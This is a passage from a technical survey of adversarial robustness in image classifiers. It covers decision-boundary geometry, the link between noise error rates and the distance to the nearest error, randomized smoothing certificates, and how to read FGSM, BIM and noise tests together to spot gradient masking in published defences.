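The subspace doesn't have to be completely random. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only perturbations that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and sizes in a photograph. This subspace had 1/228 as many dimensions as the full space, so the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimum. One combination of the words changed the label, although people could not see them in the picture.

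### How flat the boundary must be

For curved boundaries, the 2016 proof needs a limit on curvature. Each point on the boundary between two classes has, on each side, a largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. If R is the radius of the smallest of these balls, the curvature is 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary.

When m is large, the proof requires R to be at least about 5(d/m) times D, the distance to the boundary. The shortest perturbation is then between about 0.875 and 1.45 times the linear prediction, apart from variation due to the random subspace. For a search in 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least about 500D. For a single random line on CIFAR-10, the same formula gives more than 15,000D, and the full condition for small m is much stricter.

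The requirement is so strict because a perturbation in a random subspace moves far sideways, about D√(d/m), before it reaches the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/2R, so the boundary shifts by about (d/m)D²/2R. The condition keeps this shift below about D/10.

R is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so instead of measuring it for their networks, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundary in these slices was almost flat except where the regions of several classes met. For one of the networks, the curvature in the slice was low enough to satisfy the condition at m = d/1000, though they point out that a slice doesn't give the curvature that the theorem uses.

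Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices around a single image in which the boundary ranges from flat to highly curved, depending on the directions chosen. These slices can still be consistent with the table. The proof allows for the most curved direction, but a random direction combines thousands of directions, and the boundary bends towards the input in some and away from it in others. These bends partly cancel, so the effect of noise depends mostly on the average curvature.

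### Estimating the nearest error from the noise error rate

The same geometry lets a tester estimate the distance to the nearest error from a noise test. Ford and colleagues model the error set as a half-space, which means everything beyond a flat boundary at distance D. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the input towards or away from this boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. An error occurs when this movement exceeds D, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. Solving for D gives

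D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, which used these values, the noise had a typical length of 0.1√d, or 5.54. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. With μ and σ fixed, adding dimensions makes the noise longer without changing the distance to the nearest error.

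Ford and colleagues tested the formula by finding, for each image, the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They put this σ into the formula to predict the distance to the nearest error, then compared the prediction with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and some with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples. For most images, the two distances were similar.

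For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors in about 1.7% of draws. The formula gives a distance of 0.11 for that error rate, close to the 0.12 at which PGD found an error. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy images that the network had mislabelled. The network mislabelled the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy image. Averaging cancels most of the random sideways movement but keeps the small movement towards the boundary that the errors share. An attacker could therefore get much closer to the nearest error using only noise and the predicted labels.

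The network trained on PGD examples deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than its noise results predicted. An MNIST network trained the same way fit the formula even less well. It resisted small perturbations but labelled only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is probably because it had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. Changes too small to cross the threshold have almost no effect, while a slightly larger one can turn a pixel from black to white. A linear model assumes instead that the score changes steadily.

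### Where several classes meet

Where the regions of three or more classes meet, the boundary has a corner and its curvature is infinite. The 2016 theorem avoids this problem by limiting only the curvature of the boundary between each pair of classes. It also ignores classes that are too far away to affect the result.

Junctions affect the half-space formula because several classes can share the noise errors. If nine wrong classes share a 1% error rate, at least one of them accounts for a ninth or more of it. If each pairwise boundary is flat, the nearest error is then within 3.06σ of the input, whereas the formula puts it at 2.33σ. With the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet, the limit is 4.26σ, which is still less than double the formula's prediction.

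A tester can also underestimate the danger by considering only one wrong class. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 for this class, and a PGD attack aimed at a chosen wrong label found an error at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024, for the class "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies should have received that label. The paper does not report how many did, so it is unclear whether this boundary was curved or missing from the calculation.

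### Measurements of curved boundaries

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature directly on CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, although the two architectures they used date from 2016 and 2020. Around each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. It also stayed short in most of the random directions they sampled between these, though they could include only those that reached the boundary within the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, at least 40% of the sampled directions did so.

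A single flat boundary would not produce this result. Once a perfect search has used n, the direction that points straight at the boundary, every perpendicular direction runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, the search could succeed at most nine times. A search could find more directions by giving each an equal share of n, an idea related to how *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) counts perpendicular adversarial directions. But with 50 directions, the distance to the boundary along each would be √50, or about seven, times the minimum. The slow growth that Paiton and colleagues found suggests that the boundary bends around the input in some directions.

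The curvature measurements support this. At every point examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others, and the curvature was much larger within the subspaces the attack found than within random ones. This helps explain why the √(d/m) law works well even though the boundary is close in 50 directions. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so random noise rarely moves an image far within them.

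Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images, so it is odd that the adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' test fitted the half-space formula worst. Junctions may partly explain the worse fit. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes near an image. On CIFAR-10, when several classes share the noise errors, the nearest error can be up to 31% farther away than the formula predicts. PGD may also have missed closer errors, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

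### Pockets that noise misses

The linear account fails most clearly when the errors form a pocket, so that the boundary bends away from the input on all sides. Suppose the errors near a CIFAR-10 image fill a ball of radius 10 whose nearest point is 0.2 from the image. If the boundary were flat, noise with σ = 0.086 would cause an error 1% of the time. But this noise also moves the image about 4.8 sideways, where the ball's surface is 1.2 farther away. To hit the ball, the noise would have to move the image 1.4 towards it, or about 16 standard deviations. A gradient attack would need to move the image only 0.2 to cause an error, while no choice of σ would give random noise an error rate above 10⁻²⁵.

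Noise can therefore miss even a large pocket. A radius of 10 is much larger than the perturbations in these tests, but in 3,072 dimensions a boundary with that radius is still far too curved for the √d law to hold.

Fawzi and colleagues found such pockets in their 2015 experiments. Some of their support vector machines classified an image by its similarity to stored training examples. These often gave one class small pockets and the other class all the remaining space. For images of the second class, the noise radius could be infinite, because noise of any length hit the pockets too rarely to reach the 1% threshold. The nearest boundary was still only 0.16 to 0.32 away on average in the digit task, so the noise radius could exceed this distance by far more than a factor of √d. Fawzi and colleagues left these classifiers out of their noise measurements.

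Neural networks may have milder versions of this. Paiton and colleagues found that the average curvature of the boundary in ordinarily trained networks tended to be negative near adversarial examples, meaning in their convention that the boundary bends away from the input. Kurakin and colleagues found that added noise undid many BIM errors, which may be another sign of this, since noise can move an image back across a flat boundary at most half of the time.

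## Whether adversarial fragility and noise sensitivity are separate properties

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, its distance from the image determines both how much noise the classifier tolerates and how small a successful attack can be. If the errors lie in pockets that noise misses, noise tolerance and the size of the smallest successful attack can vary independently. Researchers disagree about which description fits trained networks better. If fragility and sensitivity are one property, training that removes errors in noise should also protect against attacks.

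### The case for two properties

Networks tolerate random noise many times larger in norm than the adversarial perturbations that fool them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relate this to the curvature of the loss. In most directions around an image the curvature is close to zero, so the network behaves like a linear classifier and resists noise. The curvature is high in only a few directions, and attacks tend to succeed along these. Different images share many of these directions, so a single fixed perturbation can fool a network on most images. Accidental errors scattered around each image probably would not share directions in this way.

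People also find an error easier to forgive on a very noisy image than on an attacked one, which usually looks unchanged. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) calls the network's mistakes on such unchanged-looking images "inexcusable".

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that attacks exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong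 label. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

For example, suppose every CIFAR-10 image of one class contains a fixed pattern that raises or lowers each of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.01, and every image of the other class contains its negative. If a feature multiplies each coordinate by the pattern's sign and adds up the results, the pattern contributes 30.7 to the sum. An attack at ε = 8/255 can shift the sum by 96 and reverse its sign, but changes of the same size with random signs barely affect it, as with the linear classifier described earlier. A network that relied on this feature would be robust to the noise but not to the attack.

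To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to perturb CIFAR-10 training images, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned each one a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the result. Almost every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, but when the wrong classes had been chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

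A stricter version of the experiment labeled every image with the class that follows its true class in the list. A network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every test image wrong, but accuracy was 43.7%. If the perturbations had been random noise, the network could not have learned the correct test labels from these images. Adversarial perturbations therefore contain class information that generalizes to new images.

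A second experiment removed non-robust features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from another random image and changed it until the two images produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the resulting images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 21.9% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0.0% for ordinary training on the original images. When they built the dataset from an ordinary network's activations, accuracy under attack was again 0.0%, so the gain came from the robust network's features and not from rebuilding the images.

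These experiments explain why the boundary is close, but they don't show that fragility and noise sensitivity are separate. The invented feature above gives a perfectly flat boundary, where the noise error rate exactly predicts the distance to the nearest error. Ilyas and colleagues accept a link between the two, but object that the noise account doesn't explain where the noise errors come from.

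They also allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite examples Preetum Nakkiran constructed that use no non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) formalizes this distinction, calling such cases adversarial bugs, or blind spots of one particular set of weights. An attack succeeds either way, so its success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the split between robust and non-robust features. It argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with robust ones, so they are less alien than the perturbations make them look.

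### The case for one property

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors in noise, which persist even after training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The errors were also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

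The next step is a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Its older relative concerns fences: of all regions with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. Under Gaussian noise, the corresponding shape is a half-space. Of all error sets that noise hits with probability μ, a half-space has the fewest noisy points close to it. For any error set, the probability that a noisy image lies within t of an error is therefore at least

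Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Setting this to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as in the half-space formula, but here it is an upper limit that holds for any classifier. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least 9% of noisy images lie within 0.1 of an error, half lie within 0.23, and 95% lie within 0.4.

The last premise is that real networks are already close to this limit. Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the largest value that their noise error rates allowed. Reshaping the boundary without reducing errors in noise would therefore increase the distance only slightly. PGD can miss the nearest error, though, so the true distances may be further below the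 limit than the measured ones.

The theorem applies to noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one, which may be much farther from an error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong at every point more than 5.71 from a clean image and right everywhere else. Noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is 5.54 from the clean one, so it is only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. The inequality allows this classifier even though the clean image has no error within 5.7.

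Ford and colleagues answer this question by testing the half-space formula, which roughly predicted the distance from most clean images to PGD's errors. In this example the formula gives a distance of 0.23, about 1/25 of the distance to the shell of errors. They also drew two-dimensional slices of the input space, in which an error found by noise and one found by PGD often belonged to the same connected region. In those slices, the PGD error differed only in being closer to the clean image. The pattern was less clear in other slices, particularly when the two errors had different wrong labels.

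The answer is convincing for the networks they measured, but it makes the claim about clean images empirical. The claim can still fail for a classifier whose errors lie in pockets, as it did for some of Fawzi and colleagues' support vector machines.

Ford and colleagues collected unaltered ImageNet photographs that a network misclassified but a person would classify correctly. Networks therefore also make blatant mistakes without an attack, which weakens the argument from inexcusable errors.

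### What training on one does to the other

If adversarial fragility and noise sensitivity are one property, training against either should improve both. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that training on PGD examples and training on Gaussian noise each increased both the distance to the nearest error and the noise level that caused a 1% error rate. But PGD training increased the distance more, and noise training increased the noise level more.

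They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with standard kinds of damage. These are the percentages of images classified correctly, with the first three rows averaged over five levels of severity:

| Damage | Ordinary training | PGD training | Noise, σ = 0.1 | Noise, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 | 84.6 |
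| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

PGD training improved accuracy under speckle noise by 19 percentage points but reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change by 30 points, so resistance to small attacks does not guarantee resistance to large, structured changes. Noise training reduced accuracy under the same contrast change even more. Perhaps both kinds of training make a network less sensitive to faint patterns, which are most of what a very low-contrast picture contains. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

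The benefit they report from noise training seems to conflict with the earlier noise controls, in which training on noise gave almost no protection against gradient attacks, including PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The size of the attack budget can explain the difference. If the boundary is flat and its weights are normally distributed, an 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image has the same effect as moving the image about 1.4 straight towards the boundary. Under the half-space formula, the nearest error is at least that far away only if the error rate at σ = 0.6 is at most 1%. Ford and colleagues' network trained and tested at σ = 0.25 was already wrong 38% of the time. Noise training can therefore move the boundary farther from the image and still leave it well within range of the attack.

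So the failure of noise training at 8/255 is not evidence against adversarial fragility and noise sensitivity being a single property. The success of PGD training is harder to reconcile with that view, because it moved errors farther from the inputs than we would predict from the network's noise tolerance.

MNIST is a clearer exception. The PGD-trained network mentioned earlier, which apparently applies a threshold to each pixel, resisted small perturbations but was worse than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise. Under pepper noise, which blackens scattered pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. When Ford and colleagues instead shifted pixels along random smooth paths, it did slightly better than the ordinary network, with 93.2% against 89.5%. These results are consistent with the rule that worst-case robustness guarantees average-case robustness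 at the same budget, because the network was trained for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, and both the Gaussian and the pepper noise often exceeded that.

Adversarial fragility and noise sensitivity seem closely linked in ordinarily trained networks, but not identical. The distance from an input to the decision boundary explains most of the results on both tests until training targets a particular norm and perturbation budget. A network can then improve on one test while getting worse on the other.

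### Errors outside the data

Another explanation is that attacks push images off the data manifold, the thin surface of images that the data source could produce. A network is trained on no examples off this surface, so its output there could be anything. Photographs are unsuitable for testing this because nobody knows exactly which images a camera could produce. Kindermans and Staats instead generated 60-by-60-pixel images, each containing a curve, and the task was to classify whether the curve crossed itself.

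A list of 1,200 numbers determines each curve. An attacker can change these numbers instead of the pixels, so every attacked image is still a valid drawing of a curve. A program then recomputes the true label, which removes the usual assumption that small changes to an image don't change the label. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million curves, about 55 times as many images as in ImageNet's training set, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new curves.

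PGD on the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%. PGD on the numbers behind the curve, at its most effective size, left accuracy at 94.8%. Keeping the attack on the manifold therefore removed more than 90% of the errors. The two budgets are not directly comparable, since one limits changes to the pixels and the other limits changes to the numbers. But a small budget cannot explain why the attack on the numbers was weak, because larger sizes did not make it more effective.

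The remaining errors also tended to be on curves that were harder to classify because they were close to the true boundary, where a crossing appears or disappears. Kindermans and Staats estimated each curve's distance from that boundary. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the on-manifold attack were also closer to the boundary than ordinary curves were. The pixel attack on the same network caused errors on both easy and difficult curves.

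This supports treating adversarial fragility as a separate problem from ordinary test error, yet the remedy that worked was training with noise. When Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 during training, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves. The noise spreads the training data outwards from the manifold, so the network learns how to classify points there. The size of the gain also fits the half-space formula. If the boundary is flat and the network mislabels fewer than about 3% of an image's noisy copies at this σ, there is no error within a distance of 0.15 from the image.

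Noise training worked far better here than in Ford and colleagues' experiments on photographs. The budget was small, the labels were exact and the training data were almost unlimited. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the defence to scale indefinitely. They found that PGD remained much more effective than random noise of the same length, even against the noise-trained network.

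### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses accuracy under noise to build a classifier with guaranteed worst-case robustness. It starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker must move x to change that label.

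Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label of g stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the half-space formula again with noise error rate μ = 1 − p_A. The formula gives a guaranteed radius for g, whereas it was only a prediction for f.

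For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that the f that would lose the most votes under a perturbation of length t is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. In this worst case, the original label keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ) of the votes, and it wins as long as the share is above one half. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 87% of the votes, and the share cannot fall to one half before t = 0.58.

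The guarantee covers g because g depends only on vote shares, which a small perturbation can change only slightly. It does not cover f, because f's output depends on a single point. Suppose f has a pocket of errors at a distance of 0.1 from x, so small that noise almost never lands in it. The pocket has almost no effect on the vote, but an attacker who moves x into it still makes f misclassify the image. The pocket could even contain x itself, in which case f would be wrong on the clean image and g right. For a two-class linear classifier, such pockets cannot exist, f and g are identical, and R is exactly the distance to the boundary.

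The base classifier must perform well in noise that is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. On ImageNet, with the best of their noise levels for each radius, they obtained these results:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
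| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

These radii are small for such large images, because changing every coordinate of a 224-by-224 photograph by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so each certificate relies on 100,000 noisy copies and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

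Smoothing therefore confirms part of the argument that the two are one property, since accuracy under noise is enough to obtain worst-case robustness. But only the smoothed classifier gains this robustness, and the original may remain as fragile as before. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that combine noise with adversarial training to obtain larger certified radii, or use uneven noise to certify regions that are not balls. It also lists negative results about the limits of smoothing.

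### Measures between average and worst case

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that classifiers should be trained for neither average nor worst-case performance under perturbation, because the average ignores rare failures, while the worst case lets a few rare perturbations determine the whole decision boundary and reduces accuracy on clean images. They propose counting an image as a failure only if more than a chosen share ρ of the permitted perturbations cause an error. For training, they replace the highest loss over those perturbations with the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of them.

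Rice and colleagues had proposed a different compromise in 2021. They raise the loss on each perturbation to a power q, average the results and take the qth root. This gives the ordinary average when q = 1 and approaches the highest loss as q grows. If the loss is 0.1 on 99% of perturbations and 5 on the remaining 1%, the result is 0.15 for q = 1, 0.51 for q = 2 and 3.2 for q = 10. Robey and colleagues' measure gives 0.1 if ρ is 1% and 5 if ρ is 0.5%.

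Robey and colleagues object that Rice's measure is hard to compute during training and that q has no clear meaning, whereas ρ is the share of failures allowed. They also prove that their goal need not reduce accuracy on clean images in the high-dimensional settings they analyse. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points when the goal was to classify 99% of perturbations correctly.

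*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* extends the idea from perturbations of one image to whole environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. The parameter α is the share of environments in which a model must perform well, so α = 0.5 corresponds to the typical environment and α = 1 to the worst.

This kind of tolerance suits changes that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, but it gives little protection against an attacker. For a CIFAR-10 image that meets the 99% target under uniform noise at 8/255, the nearest error may be only 0.042 away in ℓ2 if the boundary is flat. If the weights are also equal in size, an attacker can reach that error by changing each coordinate by a fifth of one brightness step. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 showed the same problem. It met the 99% target on about nine in ten of the images it had labelled correctly but got none right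 under PGD.

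## How to read the results of the tests together

If BIM doesn't fool a network, the network may be robust, or its gradients may have pointed in the wrong direction. If BIM does fool it, the network may be sensitive to changes in one chosen direction or in every direction. Running all three tests on the same images can often tell these cases apart.

### What each pattern supports

The tests should use equal conditions. Suppose the budget is ε in ℓ∞, BIM takes 20 steps, and the noise randomly adds +ε or −ε to each coordinate. The tester keeps the worst of 60 noise draws per image, which takes about as much computation as BIM. In this table, a network fails a test if its accuracy drops far below its accuracy on clean images.

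| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails all three | Generic sensitivity at this size | A budget so large that people can't recognise the images either, or a mistake in preparing them | All three tests at smaller budgets, until the network passes the noise test |
| Fails FGSM and BIM, passes noise | Adversarial fragility, with a loss straight enough for one gradient to work | Noise that is shorter than the attack after clipping, or sensitivity to the attack's texture | Noise of matched length, and the attack's perturbation shifted sideways |
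| Fails BIM alone | Adversarial fragility, with a curved loss | An FGSM test that failed because of a coding mistake or a gradient of zero | FGSM at smaller budgets, and FGSM after a random step |
| FGSM finds errors that BIM misses | A failing BIM attack | On a few images, BIM stopping at a local peak of the loss | BIM with more steps, other step sizes and restarts |
| Noise finds errors that BIM misses | A failing BIM attack, often because of masked gradients | Noise outside the budget, or a network whose output is itself random | An attack without gradients, and adversarial images made on another network |
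| Passes all three | Average-case robustness to this noise | Masked gradients, too few steps or a very small budget | Much larger budgets, AutoAttack, and an attack designed for this network |

Overall accuracy can hide the most informative of these patterns. Of the three tests, accuracy may be lowest under BIM even when BIM misses errors that noise finds near a few images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore recommends comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

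### Three invented models

The accuracies below are invented. They are for three CIFAR-10 networks on the same 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255.

| Invented model | Clean | Noise | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 88% | 3% |
| B | 88% | 70% | 61% | 79% |
| C | 85% | 84% | 82% | 81% |

Model A is adversarially fragile. Noise lowers its accuracy by one percentage point and BIM lowers it by 92, so the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation. The model would have looked robust if the tester had run only FGSM, probably because it was trained on single-step examples. The tester could check this by running FGSM at 2/255 and seeing whether accuracy is lower than at 8/255. Worst-case accuracy is already known to be at most 3%, so the tester doesn't need a stronger attack to judge robustness.

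Model B's 79% under BIM overstates its robustness, because both other tests found more errors. Of the 880 images that the network labels correctly, 90 failed under BIM, 180 under noise and 270 under FGSM. Suppose that 30 of the images that failed under noise survived FGSM, and that 40 of those that failed under BIM survived both other tests. Then 270 + 30 + 40 = 340 images failed at least one test, so the network is robust on at most 540 of the 1,000 images, or 54%. The true figure could be far lower, and the tester should fix BIM before drawing further conclusions.

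Model C has the best results and is the hardest to interpret. Its 81% accuracy would be remarkable at a budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at that budget, and the best kept 59.5%. Suppose the tester raises the budget to 128/255, or about 0.5, and BIM still leaves 79%. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a change of 0.5 per coordinate can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is 10% here, and BIM must be failing. If an attack with a different loss then cut accuracy at 8/255 to 12%, that would not contradict any of the three original results.

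### When noise beats a gradient attack

If noise finds an error within the budget, BIM could have found it too. A perfect attack would find an error near every image where noise finds one, so accuracy under that attack could not be higher than accuracy under noise. If accuracy is higher under BIM than under noise, BIM has missed errors that noise found.

These errors should also be easy for a gradient attack to find. In the earlier linear example, the attack needed only about 4% of the ε at which random signs caused an error 1% of the time. If an attack fails even with the full ε, it is probably following gradients that don't point toward the errors.

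This argument works only if the noise stays within the budget. Gaussian noise with σ = ε does not, so a misclassified input that it produces may lie outside the cube that BIM searches.

When a random search finds more errors than a gradient attack, this shows that the gradient attack is poor, but it doesn't show that the network is. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, on nine MNIST networks. It matched or beat three gradient attacks on all of them. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it left 88.56% accuracy, while the best of the gradient attacks left 90.57%. The gradient attacks had missed some errors, but the network still classified most images correctly under all four attacks.

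### Warning signs in published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. The gradient may not exist, may change at random, or may shrink to nothing or grow without limit as it passes through a very long computation. The paper lists five warning signs:

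- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient with respect to the pixel. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 against an iterative attack they built for the encoded values. Adversarial images made on a different network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which is the second warning sign.

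Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding by replacing each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, while still using the real encoding to compute the network's output. Accuracy fell to 30%. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had apparently made adversarial training less effective, probably because the network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack.

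Three other defences did worse still:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which alters an image to make it more typical of the training data (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from pieces of clean ones (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |

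Of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients, the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The two that did not obfuscate gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and Na and colleagues' cascade training. Their published claims held up, although Na and colleagues had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget.

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist, and several of its items would improve any BIM test. The tester should double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise, try at least ten random starts, and plot accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a more efficient noise test for about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand draws on each. The tester starts far from the image and, after finding an error, looks only for closer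 ones.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) propose six automated measurements that detect when a gradient attack has gone wrong, and a fix for each failure. They tested the measurements on more than 15 models.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every item on their checklist and still be useless. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in some earlier evaluation, but a new defence may cause attacks to fail in a new way. They therefore consider it essential to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence and a serious intention to break it.

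### Noise as a check on defences

Testing a defence in Gaussian noise takes less computation than running an iterative gradient attack. Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy in noise of several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, coarser pixel values, a trained denoiser, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these defences disrupted gradients without making networks robust. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. Ford and colleagues conclude that the defences' designers could have found the problem themselves with this test.

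The check works because noise needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect the error rate in noise. If a defence moves a flat boundary away from the images, that error rate must fall. If it stays the same, the boundary has probably not moved, and a higher accuracy under BIM probably comes from a weaker attack.

A defence can pass the random noise test and still fail under attack, as Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-18 did. Carlini and colleagues advise against training on the same noise used in the test, because the result is then weak evidence of general robustness.

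The check can also wrongly flag a defence that works. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small attacks but does worse than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise. The ImageNet experiment can't show how often this happens, because all the defences in it were already known to be ineffective and Ford and colleagues could find no robust ImageNet network to include. A defence that doesn't improve performance in noise is suspect, but an improvement is only weak evidence that the defence works.

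### Networks that use randomness

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an image, such as how to resize it or which parts of the network to switch off. The gradient at the same point therefore changes each time, and BIM follows whichever one it computes.

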